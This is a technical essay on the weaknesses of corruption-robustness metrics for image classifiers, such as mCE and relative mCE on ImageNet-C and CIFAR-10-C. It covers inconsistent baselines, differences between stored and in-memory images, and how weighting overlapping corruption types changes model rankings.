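If two models keep the same share of their accuracy on corrupted images, the more accurate one loses more points, so unchanged robustness means something different under each measure. AlexNet loses 35.4 points and keeps 37.3% of its accuracy. If ResNet-50 lost the same number of points, its accuracy on corrupted images would be 76.1 − 35.4 = 40.7%. If it kept the same share, its accuracy would be 37.3% of 76.1, or 28.4%. Its actual accuracy is 39.0%, slightly below the first figure and well above the second.

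The two measures rank a pair of models differently when the more accurate model has the larger drop, but the ratio of the drops is smaller than the ratio of the clean accuracies. ResNet-50's drop is 1.05 times AlexNet's and its clean accuracy is 1.35 times AlexNet's, so the measures rank these two models differently. If two models have equal clean accuracy, the ratio of their clean accuracies is 1, so no pair of drops can meet this condition and the measures always rank the models the same way.

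Accuracy also can't fall below zero, so AlexNet can lose at most 56.5 points, while ResNet-50 can lose 76.1. If a corruption were so severe that both networks got every image wrong, they would be equally useless, but ResNet-50's relative CE would be 135. This happens in practice too. On impulse noise, VGG-11 and AlexNet make the same number of mistakes (a CE of 100), yet VGG-11's relative CE is 125. On JPEG compression, its CE is again 100 and its relative CE is 174. VGG-11's relative CE is higher because it is more accurate than AlexNet on undamaged images.

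A network can improve its relative mCE by getting worse at clean images. With AlexNet's divisors, each extra point of clean error lowers relative mCE by about 3.3 points if the errors on damaged images stay the same. A ResNet-50 with a clean error of 25.5% instead of 23.9%, and no other change, would score 99.8 and beat AlexNet's 100. Accuracy retained has the same defect, because lower clean accuracy shrinks the denominator and raises the fraction.

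*Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)* (2024), which tests models that answer questions about pictures, divides the drop in accuracy by clean accuracy to separate base performance from the evaluation and make it fairer. In *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022), Siedel, Vock and colleagues subtract clean accuracy from accuracy under corruption, which they call a useful way to isolate robustness, and then divide the result by clean accuracy so that classifiers can be compared. Their score equals accuracy retained minus one, which would be −0.49 for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C and −0.63 for AlexNet.

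Their score has a clearer meaning than the same ratio on ImageNet-C, though, because the random noise they add is no larger than half the smallest distance between any two images of different classes. On CIFAR-10 this lets each pixel change by up to 27 colour grades out of 255. Noise this small can't turn an image of one class into an image of another, so a classifier could in principle resist all of it, and any loss of accuracy is avoidable. The ImageNet-C severity levels have no such guarantee, and at level 5 some of the loss may be unavoidable for any classifier.

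Dividing doesn't necessarily remove the influence of clean accuracy either. *Robust Onion* (2026), a study of object detectors that accept free-text labels, uses accuracy retained and describes it as independent of absolute performance, but finds a linear relationship between the two across detectors, with exceptions that are mostly fine-tuned models. Better detectors may withstand damage better, but a high score could still partly reflect good performance on clean images, which the division was supposed to rule out.

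### The classifier that always guesses

A classifier that gives every image the same label has an accuracy of 0.1% on ImageNet's clean validation set and on all 75 corrupted test sets, because each of the 1,000 labels has 50 images. Its error doesn't rise under corruption, so its relative mCE is 0, about 100 points better than that of every real network in the table. Its mCE is 129, which is about as bad as mCE gets. Its accuracy retained is 100% (0.1% divided by 0.1%), so that measure also fails to show how bad the classifier is.

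Nobody would submit such a classifier, but a diluted version of it shows why the problem also affects ordinary comparisons. Suppose we replace ResNet-50's answer with a fixed label on a random 5% of images, damaged or not. Its clean accuracy falls from 76.1% to 72.3%, and its accuracy on damaged images falls from 39.0% to 37.1%. Yet the drop between the two shrinks by 5%, to 35.2 points, and relative mCE also falls by 5%, from 105.0 to 99.8. The modified network beats AlexNet on both measures, while the original loses to it. Accuracy retained stays at 51%, because both accuracies fall in the same proportion. This seems to me the best reason to prefer dividing the accuracies to subtracting them, although neither method penalizes the modification.

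*A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* (2020) postulates that robustness is separate from accuracy, and that a classifier that always gives the same answer is maximally robust. On this view, the two aims need not conflict, but a robustness score should measure only whether small changes to the input change the output, leaving users to look at accuracy separately. Someone who accepts the postulate can't object that relative mCE favours a constant classifier, only that people sometimes read it without the clean error.

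Hendrycks and Dietterich use the word "robustness" in more than one sense. The conference paper defines corruption robustness as the probability of a correct answer on a corrupted image, averaged over corruptions. If all 75 test sets count equally, that probability rose from 21.1% for AlexNet to 39.0% for ResNet-50, so by this definition robustness nearly doubled. "Robustness in itself" must therefore mean how little a model's accuracy declines from clean to corrupted images.

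The paper's second benchmark, ImageNet-P, adds a third measure, which is how often a model's top answer changes from one image to the next in sequences of slightly altered images, again relative to AlexNet. A constant classifier would be perfect here too, because its answer never changes. ResNet-50 scores 58.0, so by this measure it is much steadier than AlexNet. The paper reports no natural way to define a relative version of this score. "Barely changed" applies only to relative mCE, which has the least direct bearing of the three measures on how many damaged images a network gets right.

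### When the drop is a fair comparison

The original reason for subtracting clean error is still a good one, because mCE alone can hide a graceful decline. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) uses relative mCE for the same reason, to check that a gain in robustness isn't a by-product of better performance on clean images.

The drop in accuracy is also easy to use, because an engineer can subtract it from a network's accuracy on clean test images to estimate its accuracy in bad conditions. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, measure robustness by this drop because, they say, industry generally estimates it that way. AlexNet and ResNet-50 have similar drops, with 35 and 37 extra mistakes per hundred images.

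Laugros and colleagues attach a condition, however: comparing the drops of two models requires checking that their clean accuracies are comparable. AlexNet and ResNet-50 are 19.6 points apart, so the comparison behind the "barely changed" claim doesn't meet it. (The condition is hard to keep. Laugros and colleagues report that all their experiments satisfy it, but their list of models runs from ResNet-18 to a ResNeXt-101, and Hendrycks and Dietterich give networks of those names clean errors of 30.2% and 21.0%.)

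Four pairs among the seven networks come close to meeting it, with clean errors less than two points apart. They are ResNet-50 and VGG-19+BN, VGG-19+BN and VGG-19, ResNet-18 and VGG-11, and AlexNet and SqueezeNet. The first network in each pair does better on mCE, relative mCE, accuracy drop and accuracy retained. The clearest case is ResNet-18 against VGG-11. Their clean errors are 30.2% and 31.0%, but VGG-11 loses six points more accuracy when images are damaged. Here relative mCE supports a conclusion about design, that this ResNet withstands damage better than a VGG network of about the same accuracy. It can't support a similar conclusion about AlexNet, because SqueezeNet is the only later network in the table with a similar clean error.

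*Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms* includes a more recent comparison in which the condition fails. Its method, ReLIC, trains a ResNet-50 without labels and then fits a simple classifier on top. The resulting model has a clean accuracy of 70.3%, 5.8 points below the ordinary ResNet-50. Their mCE scores are nearly equal, at 76.4 for ReLIC and 76.7 for the ordinary ResNet-50, but their relative mCE scores are 87.7 and 105.0.

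ReLIC's lower clean accuracy accounts for all of its 17-point advantage in relative mCE, so the advantage is not a gain in robustness. Each extra point of clean error lowers relative mCE by 3.3 points, so a difference of 5.8 points lowers it by about 19. On brightness, for example, ReLIC makes more mistakes than the ordinary network (a CE of 60.2 against 57), but its relative CE is about half as large (33.4 against 62). A user would get about the same number of correct answers on corrupted images from either network, and noticeably more on clean images from the ordinary one.

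The comparison with SimCLR, another method that trains without labels, is much fairer because SimCLR's clean accuracy is 69.3%. ReLIC does better on both scores, with an mCE of 76.4 against 87.5 and a relative mCE of 87.7 against 111.9.

In the same tables, relative mCE also ranks the first version of ReLIC above the second, although the first is worse on almost every test set. The second version, trained with the help of a slowly updated copy of the network, reaches 74.8% clean accuracy. It makes fewer mistakes than the first on clean images and on fourteen of the fifteen corruption types, all except contrast, and its mCE is 70.8 against 76.4. But its relative mCE is slightly worse, at 88.4 against 87.7. Its accuracy also drops slightly more under corruption (30.6 points against 30.4, calculated from the published CEs), though it retains a larger share of its clean accuracy (59% against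 57%).

### Ranks instead of points

Later authors seem to have changed or replaced relative mCE more often than they have argued against it. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025), which compares network designs, uses a replacement that avoids the choice between subtracting and dividing. It ranks the models by accuracy on clean images and again on noisy ones, then takes the difference between each model's two ranks. A model that ranks higher on noisy images than on clean ones has resisted the noise better than its neighbours. Only the order of the accuracies affects the result. The argument for the method assumes that accuracy falls roughly in a straight line as the noise gets stronger, so models change places because their accuracies fall at different rates.

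Across all fifteen corruption types, this measure changes the ranking of the seven networks only slightly. AlexNet moves up one place, past SqueezeNet, and ResNet-18 moves up one place, past VGG-19. The other three networks, including ResNet-50, keep their positions. A classifier that guesses would rank last on both lists and score zero, which is more sensible than giving it a perfect score.

The method's result depends on which other models are in the list. The paper warns against reading much into the absolute value and instead uses it to compare pairs of designs. A model that ranks first on clean images also cannot rise. ResNet-50 is first on both lists, so its rank would be the same whether it had kept 60% or 95% of its accuracy on damaged images.

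## Why published mCE figures often cannot be compared

Hendrycks and Dietterich report an mCE of 76.7 for an ordinarily trained ResNet-50. Another paper reports both 75.3 and 100 for the same architecture, and papers that leave out the baseline model would report about 61. All of these figures are correct, but researchers have changed the images, the corruption types, the baseline model or the formula while mostly keeping the name mCE. Two equally good networks can therefore have published scores that differ by tens of points.

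### Stored files and corruptions made in memory

Researchers who run the corruption code themselves and pass the corrupted images straight to the network avoid the slight JPEG compression in the released ImageNet-C files.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested Inception v3, an image classifier from Google, on corrupted images in memory and on the released compressed files. They trained one copy normally and another on images with added Gaussian noise. At the strongest level of Gaussian noise, the noise-trained copy classified 57% of the images correctly in memory but only 10% of the released files. It labelled one noisy picture a space shuttle with 99% confidence, but labelled the compressed version, which looks almost identical to people, a submarine with 52% confidence.

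The paper's averages are less useful than this example because they cover different sets of corruptions. The ordinary copy scores 45.0% in memory and 38.8% on the released files, but the in-memory average leaves out motion blur, snow and frost, which the team could not generate because of software problems. A fair comparison has to be made one corruption type at a time. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five severity levels, and the figures for fog and contrast on the released files are averages of the published results for each level.

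| Corruption type | Ordinary copy, in memory (%) | Noise-trained copy, in memory (%) | Ordinary copy, stored files (%) | Noise-trained copy, stored files (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3 | 67.5 | 36.6 | 40.3 |
| Defocus blur | 40.3 | 43.4 | 31.1 | 32.9 |
| Glass blur | 26.4 | 39.4 | 19.3 | 29.8 |
| Zoom blur | 31.6 | 33.0 | 30.1 | 33.1 |
| Fog | 60.0 | 54.0 | 52.4 | 52.3 |
| Contrast | 45.2 | 39.0 | 35.9 | 35.8 |

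The ordinary copy loses between 1.5 and 9 points to compression on these types. Compression also changes how much noise training appears to help. In memory, noise training gains 27 points on Gaussian noise but loses about 6 points each on fog and contrast. On the stored files, the gain on Gaussian noise shrinks to under 4 points and the losses on fog and contrast almost disappear. Averaged over these six types and the other two kinds of noise, noise training gains about 11 points in memory and 3 on the stored files.

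This is probably because JPEG compression discards and distorts fine detail, so the noise in the file differs from the noise the network trained on. A score from the stored files measures resistance to noise followed by compression.

Testing on compressed images isn't necessarily worse, since most pictures people take end up compressed, but the in-memory version is better for measuring how a network copes with noise alone. Regenerating the images also depends on installed software, which is why Ford and colleagues could not generate three of the types. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* also used the in-memory version and had to leave out three types. That twelve-type version is available in TensorFlow Datasets, a public collection of ready-made datasets, so there are now two public sets of corrupted ImageNet images.

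### Mixing the two in one fraction

The divisor makes this worse, because the published AlexNet errors were measured on the stored files. Dividing errors measured on images corrupted in memory by those AlexNet errors gives a number that looks like an mCE but is far too low.

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* reports an average in-memory accuracy of 50.9% for an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 on the twelve corruption types. Dividing the model's error on each type by AlexNet's stored-file error and averaging the results gives 62.6. Hendrycks and Dietterich's ResNet-50 averages 76.8 on the same types, 14.2 points higher.

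Some of that gap comes from training, not compression. Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, tested a ResNet-50 on the stored files. The network's clean accuracy is 76.4%, almost the same as the 76.2% of the network tested on in-memory images, and the two papers share several authors. Its average corruption error on the twelve types is 74.2. That leaves nearly 12 points for the change of images, more than most training methods gain.

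*CEB Improves Model Robustness* warns that different groups have used slightly different pipelines for ImageNet-C, and cites *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* as the source of its AlexNet figures and data formulation. But the ImageNet-C table in that paper covers five networks, none of them AlexNet, and omits motion blur, snow and frost, three corruptions that the CEB paper reports, so the citation does little to clarify which figures and data were used.

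In the February 2020 CEB preprint, a ResNet-50 trained with CEB and without extra data augmentation has an average error of 61.5% and an mCE of 77.7, which is 1.26 times the average error. This ratio is between 1.26 and 1.27 for all seven networks in Hendrycks and Dietterich's table. The divisors were therefore probably the usual AlexNet errors, and the images were probably the stored ones, but readers have to infer this from the ratio.

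The score also changed between versions of the paper. The journal version gives a network described the same way an average error of 56.9% and an mCE of 72.0. Both numbers fell, so the change must come from the network or the test images, not the divisor. A citation of the paper's mCE for this network is ambiguous unless it names the version.

### Another network in the divisor

The appendix of *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* defines mCE more generally, keeping the arithmetic of the original score but allowing any number of corruption types and severity levels and any baseline model. With fifteen types, five levels and AlexNet as the baseline, this definition gives the original score.

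Lopes and colleagues report two versions of mCE side by side. Their "Original mCE" column uses the stored files, covers fifteen corruption types and divides by AlexNet's errors. Their "mCE" column covers twelve types without the extra compression and divides by the errors of their own ResNet-50, trained with only mirrored and cropped images. That ResNet-50 scores 0.753 in the first column and 1.00 in the second.

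Patch Gaussian adds noise to a random square of each training image. It lowers ResNet-50's original, AlexNet-based score by 5% to 0.714, and the other score by 13% to 0.872. A reader who took the 0.872 for an AlexNet-based score would think the method had made ResNet-50 much worse than the published 76.7.

The two columns can also disagree about which method is better. Dropblock, which blanks out regions of a network's internal signals during training, beats training with Gaussian noise on the original mCE, 0.734 to 0.739, but loses on the other score, 0.971 to 0.898. When Lopes and colleagues leave out the three noise types, Dropblock is ahead in both columns (0.743 against 0.754, and 0.974 against 0.991). So the reversal comes from the noise types, as the results of Ford and colleagues would predict. The change of baseline can reorder models by itself, but it isn't needed to explain this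 reversal.

On CIFAR-10-C, the same paper divides each network's errors by those of an ordinarily trained network of the same design. Its two baselines, a Wide ResNet and a Shake-Shake network, therefore both score 1.000, although their clean accuracies differ (96.2% and 96.8%). With Patch Gaussian, the Wide ResNet scores 0.797 and the Shake-Shake network scores 0.713. The Shake-Shake network improved more relative to its own baseline, but the scores don't show which network makes fewer mistakes.

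### CIFAR-10-C has no standard divisor

AlexNet is a network for ImageNet, so people who use the small-image benchmark have to pick another baseline or go without one. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* uses its own ordinarily trained Wide ResNet, and the CEB paper borrows that baseline. *PDE+* uses ResNet-18. Ford and colleagues report plain accuracy. (The stored-file problem doesn't arise here, because the CIFAR-10-C files are uncompressed arrays.)

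A strong baseline on an easy dataset makes the score unstable. The Wide ResNet misclassifies only about 5% of the brightness images. If a second training run of the same network got 6% wrong, every other model's corruption error on brightness would fall by about a sixth.

This may partly explain why two papers with several authors in common report different mCEs for similar networks. Both train a Wide ResNet of the same size with Gaussian noise of the same maximum strength, and both divide its error rates by those of an ordinarily trained Wide ResNet. One reports an mCE of 0.983 and the other 0.887. Their figures for an adversarially trained network, one trained on images altered to fool it, are closer, at 1.083 and 1.049.

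Two papers can both test on fifteen corruption types without using the same fifteen. The CIFAR-10-C table in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* replaces two of Hendrycks and Dietterich's original types, Gaussian noise and frost, with speckle noise and Gaussian blur, which they supplied for tuning. Ford and colleagues make the same substitutions, while *PDA* lists the original fifteen.

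Even mCE figures that share a baseline may not be comparable. The CEB paper reports an mCE of 52.0 for its best CIFAR-10 network. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* uses the same baseline and reports 63.8 for AutoAugment, a learned recipe for altering training images. The standard AutoAugment recipe for CIFAR-10 changes brightness and contrast, which are also in the test. The 63.8 comes from a recipe without those two operations, while the 52.0 comes from one that includes them. The CEB paper points this out and says its results are unsuitable for direct comparison with others.

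*PDA* raises a similar problem because its ImageNet experiments use only 200 of the 1,000 classes, for simplicity. Choosing among fewer labels is easier, so AlexNet's published errors would be the wrong divisor for a network trained that way. *PDA* also describes its method as "about 10% above" a rival on mCE, which is unclear because lower scores are better and the 10% could mean percentage points or a relative difference.

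### The same name with no baseline at all

Siedel, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random p-norm Corruptions*, define mCE as

$$\text{mCE} = \frac{1}{5\cdot 19}\sum_{s=1}^{5}\sum_{c=1}^{19}E_{s,c}$$

This is the raw mean corruption error over nineteen corruption types, the usual fifteen plus the four extra ones. They describe its baseline as a 100% error rate, the hypothetical baseline that Hendrycks and Dietterich allowed. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* also drops the baseline and notes that this differs from the original paper. Its formula averages over severity levels for a single corruption type, and the text adds the average over types. The same work describes RobustBench and RobustART, two large public benchmarks of robust models, as using only accuracy, so their scores can't be mistaken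 for mCE.

Siedel and colleagues give each network three scores with mCE in the name. For an ordinarily trained DenseNet on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, the average over nineteen corruption types is 51.33. Without the four noise types it is 46.19. The third score, 53.70, replaces the usual corruptions with ninety kinds and strengths of random noise. All three are error rates in percent, so a score copied into another paper needs its subscript to show which average it is.

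They also propose a score for noise too faint for people to notice, the imperceptible corruption error. It divides the rise in error by clean error:

$$\text{iCE} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}E_i - E_{\text{clean}}}{n\cdot E_{\text{clean}}}$$

with six kinds of noise, so $n = 6$. The formula has the same missing brackets as relative CE. If clean error came off only once, a classifier that the noise did not affect at all would score 83%. The published scores are 12.41% for the ordinary DenseNet and close to zero for most networks trained on noise, so clean error must come off six times. The ordinary network's error therefore rises from 23.2% to about 26.1%.

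### One ResNet-50, eight numbers

The table shows results for an ordinarily trained ResNet-50. They come from three training runs whose clean accuracies are within half a percentage point of each other. Figures marked with an asterisk are calculated from published ones.

| Quantity | Images | Types | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mCE, Hendrycks and Dietterich | stored | 15 | AlexNet | 76.7 |
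| "Original mCE", Lopes and colleagues | stored | 15 | AlexNet | 75.3 |
| "mCE", Lopes and colleagues | no extra compression | 12 | the same network | 100 |
| Raw mean corruption error | stored | 15 | none | 61.0* |
| Raw mean corruption error | in memory | 12 | none | 49.1 |
| In-memory errors over stored AlexNet errors | mixed | 12 | AlexNet | 62.6* |
| Relative mCE, Hendrycks and Dietterich | stored | 15 | AlexNet | 105.0 |
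| Average error minus clean error | stored | 15 | none | 37.1* |

Suppose one paper reports an mCE of 61.0 for its ResNet-50 without normalizing by a baseline. The network is no better than the ResNet-50 with an mCE of 76.7 in Hendrycks and Dietterich's table, but a reader who compares the two figures could mistake the difference for an improvement of almost 16 points. The network would also seem to beat ResNeXt-101, a much larger network with an mCE of 62.2. To reach a normalized mCE of 61.0, a ResNet-50 would need a raw mean corruption error of about 48%, 13 points lower than it has. For comparison, Patch Gaussian, which its inventors presented as the state of the art in 2019, lowered the original mCE by 3.9 points.

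Readers can also use the table to guess the formula in ImageNet papers that don't explain it. Most of these papers include an ordinary ResNet-50 for comparison. If its score is around 76, the paper probably uses AlexNet and the stored files. A score near 61 suggests that there is no baseline, and a score of 100 suggests that the ResNet-50 is itself the baseline. Scores between 49 and 63 are ambiguous because in-memory images can also produce them. The check doesn't work on CIFAR-10-C, which has no agreed score for any network.

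### What a paper has to state

A reader can compare two mCE figures only if both papers give the following details.

- Whether the images are the released files or newly generated ones, and for new ones, which code made them and whether anything compressed them afterwards.
- The corruption types by name, because "fifteen types" has meant different sets, and the severity levels.
- The baseline model, its error on each type, and the images on which someone measured those errors. "Relative to AlexNet" leaves out the last of these.
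- The formula, with brackets, including whether the score is a fraction or a percentage and whether clean error comes off at every severity level.
- The network's clean error and the number of classes it chooses between.
- Any training alteration that resembles a corruption in the test, such as added noise or changes of brightness and contrast.
- The network's raw error on each corruption type, averaged over the severity levels.

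The raw errors for each corruption type are the most valuable figures to report, because readers can combine them with any baseline and any choice of corruption types. There are fifteen per network, which fit in an appendix. They can't correct for differences in the images, so a paper that lists only the raw errors still has to identify the source of its images.

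## Equal weight for fifteen overlapping corruption types

The mCE gives each of the fifteen corruption errors a weight of one fifteenth. Three of the corruption types are noises and four are blurs, so nearly half of the weight goes to two kinds of damage. A reader who has a network's fifteen raw errors can average them differently, but most readers only get the mCE.

### What a plain mean assumes

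An equal-weight average suits someone whose camera produces all fifteen corruption types equally often, even if some types resemble each other. If shot noise and Gaussian noise each occur as often as fog, the two together should get twice fog's weight, even if every network that handles one also handles the other.

Hendrycks and Dietterich write that progress on the benchmark "should indicate general robustness gains", because the corruptions are diverse and numerous. Similar types weaken that inference. If robustness to Gaussian noise brings robustness to shot noise with little extra work, the two types together provide little more evidence about a network than one of them would, yet they count twice. A training method that lowers the corruption error on each of the three noises by 15 points lowers mCE by 3 points. To lower mCE by as much through fog alone, ResNet-50 would have to cut its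 corruption error on fog from 66 to 21.

The weights matter most when a method helps on some types and hurts on others. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) measures how five training techniques affect error on each of the nineteen corruption types in CIFAR-10-C, at severity level 3. W-DRO, which trains a network to withstand the worst small shift in its data, lowers error on fifteen types but raises it by 6.2 points on contrast and 2.6 on fog. KL-tilt lowers error on five types and raises it on four. These effects remain significant after correction for 95 tests, although the paper describes its standard errors as lower bounds. W-DRO looks better on average, but it would be a bad choice for a camera that mostly works in fog.

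No choice of weights or baseline can reverse the ranking of two models if one has the lower corruption error on all fifteen types. If the other model has the lower error on even one type, some weighting ranks it ahead, though possibly only one that gives that type nearly all the weight.

Other scores don't allow such a simple check. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) compares four confidence scores meant to predict when a fixed ResNet-50 will misclassify an ImageNet-C image. It uses AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a misclassified image as riskier than a correctly classified one. The two images can have different corruption types, so one confidence score can beat another on every type separately and still lose on a mixture of types.

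In 15 of 18 comparisons, one confidence score won in all four families (noise, blur, weather and digital) on the first half of the data. All 15 results held on the other half for every mixture of the families. When the fifteen types were treated as separate groups, one score won in every group in 14 comparisons. Ten of those results held for every mixture of the types, three were undecided, and in one the winning score lost by at least 0.05 for some mixture. Reweighting whole families may therefore miss reversals that reweighting the individual types would reveal, at least for failure detectors.

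### Training on one corruption and testing on another

*Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) proposes a way to measure how much two corruption types overlap. It defines two types as overlapping when networks' robustness to one is correlated with their robustness to the other, and it tests this by training networks.

The method starts with two corruption types, $c_1$ and $c_2$, and three untrained copies of the same network. The standard copy trains on undamaged images only. The copy $m_1$ trains with the same settings, except that its training images include some damaged with $c_1$, and $m_2$ does the same with $c_2$. All three copies then classify the clean test images, the same images damaged with $c_1$, and the same images damaged with $c_2$. For each copy $m$ and type $c$, the robustness score is

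$$R_c^m = \frac{A_c}{A_{\text{clean}}}$$

where $A_c$ is the copy's accuracy on images damaged with $c$. This is the accuracy retained, for a single corruption type. The overlapping score is

$$O_{c_1,c_2} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{m_1}-R_{c_2}^{\text{standard}}}{R_{c_2}^{m_2}-R_{c_2}^{\text{standard}}}+\frac{R_{c_1}^{m_2}-R_{c_1}^{\text{standard}}}{R_{c_1}^{m_1}-R_{c_1}^{\text{standard}}}\right)\right\}$$

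The first fraction divides the gain on $c_2$ from training on $c_1$ by the gain on $c_2$ from training on $c_2$ itself. The second fraction does the same for $c_1$. If the two types are identical, both fractions and the score are 1. If training on one type gives no gain on the other, the score is 0.

Suppose the standard copy retains 40% of its accuracy under either corruption, and each specially trained copy retains 90% on its own type. On the other type, $m_1$ retains 80% and $m_2$ retains 70%. The fractions are $(80-40)/(90-40) = 40/50$ and $(70-40)/(90-40) = 30/50$, and their average, 0.7, is the overlapping score.

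Laugros and colleagues computed the score for every pair of ImageNet-C corruption types on ImageNet-100, which keeps every tenth ImageNet class. The specially trained copies saw one corruption on half the images of each training batch. The team used two designs, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, which gave very similar scores. The work required training thirty models and took two weeks on one GPU. The noises overlap strongly with each other, and the types that damage texture (noises, blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression) overlap significantly as a group.

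Because the score takes a maximum with zero, a pair in which training on one type makes the network worse on the other gets the same 0 as an unrelated pair. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, for example, found that noise training reduced their network's accuracy on fog and contrast. A fraction in the score can also become unstable when training on a type barely improves performance on that type, because its denominator is then close to zero.

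*Robust Weight Signatures* (2023) also supports the grouping. Training on corruption types from the same family changes a network's weights in similar ways, and when models trained on one type are tested on the others, their results follow the same grouping. The paper notes that different families "may even offset each other's robustness", which an average over all the types can't show.

An older experiment shows that corruption types can overlap partially. Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich retrained networks on blurred images. Laugros and colleagues cite this work as evidence that training on camera-shake blur helps with defocus blur and vice versa, while Hendrycks and Dietterich cite it as evidence that training on one type of blur is not enough for networks to generalize to others. Both can be true if the overlap is between 0 and 1.

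Overlap between types also depends on what one correlates. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (2022) measures redundancy by correlating the errors that different corruptions cause in a model that predicts which way surfaces in a scene face. The average correlation is only 0.32 within a set of ordinary corruptions like those of ImageNet-C, 0.28 within a set that takes the scene's depth into account, and 0.30 between the two sets. By this measure the types look fairly distinct. But *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) finds a very strong correlation between object detectors' average scores on fifteen ordinary corruptions and on ten of the depth-aware ones. Two sets of corruptions can therefore cause different errors and still lead to similar rankings of models.

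### Eight types against seven

For each ImageNet-C type, Laugros and colleagues averaged its overlapping scores with the other fourteen. The eight types that contribute most to the overlap are the three noises, the four blurs and pixelation. The other seven are snow, frost, fog, brightness, contrast, elastic transformation and JPEG compression, though the same paper also lists JPEG compression among the texture-damaging types that overlap significantly.

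They then compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with four versions trained to be robust. SIN+IN trains on ordinary images and copies repainted in the style of other pictures. AugMix blends several simple alterations of each image. ANT adds noise that a second network learns to make as damaging as possible, and DeepAugment alters images by passing them through a network with distorted internals.

The first two columns of numbers below are the published average corruption errors, and the others are calculated from them. "Eight as one" treats the eight overlapping types as a single type with the same weight as fog.

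| Model | Eight overlapping types | Other seven | Average of all fifteen | Two groups weighted equally | Eight as one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 81 | 73 | 77.3 | 77.0 | 74.0 |
| SIN+IN | 71 | 68 | 69.6 | 69.5 | 68.4 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 65.5 | 65.5 | 65.1 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 63.7 | 64.0 | 67.0 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60.9 | 61.0 | 62.5 |

The ordinary network's figures agree with Hendrycks and Dietterich's results for ResNet-50, which average 80.5 on the eight types and 72.7 on the seven.

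All four methods improve more on the eight types than on the seven. ANT gains 21 points on the eight and 5 on the seven. The ordinary network starts with more errors on the eight, but this doesn't explain the difference, because ANT also removes a larger share of the corruption error there, about a quarter compared with 7% on the seven.

Weighting the two groups equally leaves the five models in the same order, because eight of fifteen is already close to half and the correction moves only about 3% of the weight. A moderate reweighting could reverse only ANT and AugMix. ANT is 6 points better on the eight types and 3 points worse on the seven, so AugMix moves ahead when the eight get less than a third of the total weight. Because the published scores are whole numbers, the exact threshold could be anywhere from 22% to 44%. In the last column, the eight have only an eighth of the weight, and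 AugMix leads ANT by almost 2 points. This weighting would be right only if the eight types were complete duplicates, which is a stronger claim than the overlapping scores support. SIN+IN ties with ANT on the seven types alone and trails it whenever the eight have any weight. DeepAugment comes first and the ordinary network last under every weighting of the two groups.

Weighting the four families in the ImageNet-C paper equally would make the imbalance slightly worse. Noise has only three types, so its share would rise from 20% to 25%, and the eight overlapping types would have 56% of the weight instead of 53%. For the seven networks in Hendrycks and Dietterich's main results, weighting by family changes each mCE by at most about half a point and does not change their ranking.

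Laugros and colleagues call the larger gains on blurs than on brightness "a direct consequence of the unbalance of ImageNet-C", because researchers used the benchmark as their reference while developing these methods. That claim seems too strong, since ANT trains on noise by design and would do well on noise whatever the benchmark contained. Researchers may also choose noise because it is easy to generate during training. Still, the results show that a lower mCE from one of these methods mostly reflects better performance on noise, blur and pixelation.

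### Damage that ImageNet-C leaves out

The same method can find corruption types that the benchmark doesn't cover. Laugros and colleagues computed overlapping scores between the fifteen types and other corruptions, including shear and rain. Two of these had no overlap with any of the fifteen. *Border* fills a band around the edge of the image, 10 to 45 pixels wide, with one shade. *Obstruction* does the same to a randomly placed square with sides of 50 to 120 pixels. On an image 224 pixels wide, the band hides between 17% and 64% of the area and the square between 5% and 29%.

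The table shows the published corruption errors on both new types and two averages that include them. The first average counts the new types as a sixteenth and seventeenth type. The second gives a third of the weight to the eight overlapping types, a third to the other seven, and a third to the two new ones.

| Model | Border | Obstruction | Average of seventeen types | Three groups weighted equally |
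|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 53 | 63 | 75.0 | 70.7 |
| SIN+IN | 56 | 69 | 68.8 | 67.2 |
| AugMix | 50 | 63 | 64.5 | 62.5 |
| ANT | 58 | 71 | 63.8 | 64.2 |
| DeepAugment | 60 | 72 | 61.5 | 62.7 |

SIN+IN, ANT and DeepAugment do worse than the ordinary network on both borders and obstructions. DeepAugment, the best of the five on ImageNet-C, is the worst here. AugMix is slightly better than the ordinary network on borders and equal to it on obstructions.

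Adding the two types to the plain average doesn't change the order, but it shrinks ANT's lead over AugMix to 0.6 points, which is within rounding. Weighting the three groups equally puts AugMix ahead of ANT and level with DeepAugment. For someone who cares about dirt on a lens or objects in front of the camera, mCE is misleading about three of these four methods. Reweighting the fifteen types can't fix this, because none of them covers those problems.

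### Forty corruptions and five natural test sets

If the aim is to predict how well networks will perform on unfamiliar images, researchers can test which mix of corruptions predicts this best. Laugros and colleagues did so in their second 2021 paper, on natural distribution shifts. They started with 40 corruptions and computed the overlapping score for every pair, again with ResNet-18 on ImageNet-100, which gave each corruption a list of 40 scores. They then grouped corruptions with similar lists using K-means, a standard clustering method, and raised the number of clusters until the average correlation between lists in the same cluster exceeded 0.5, which happened at six.

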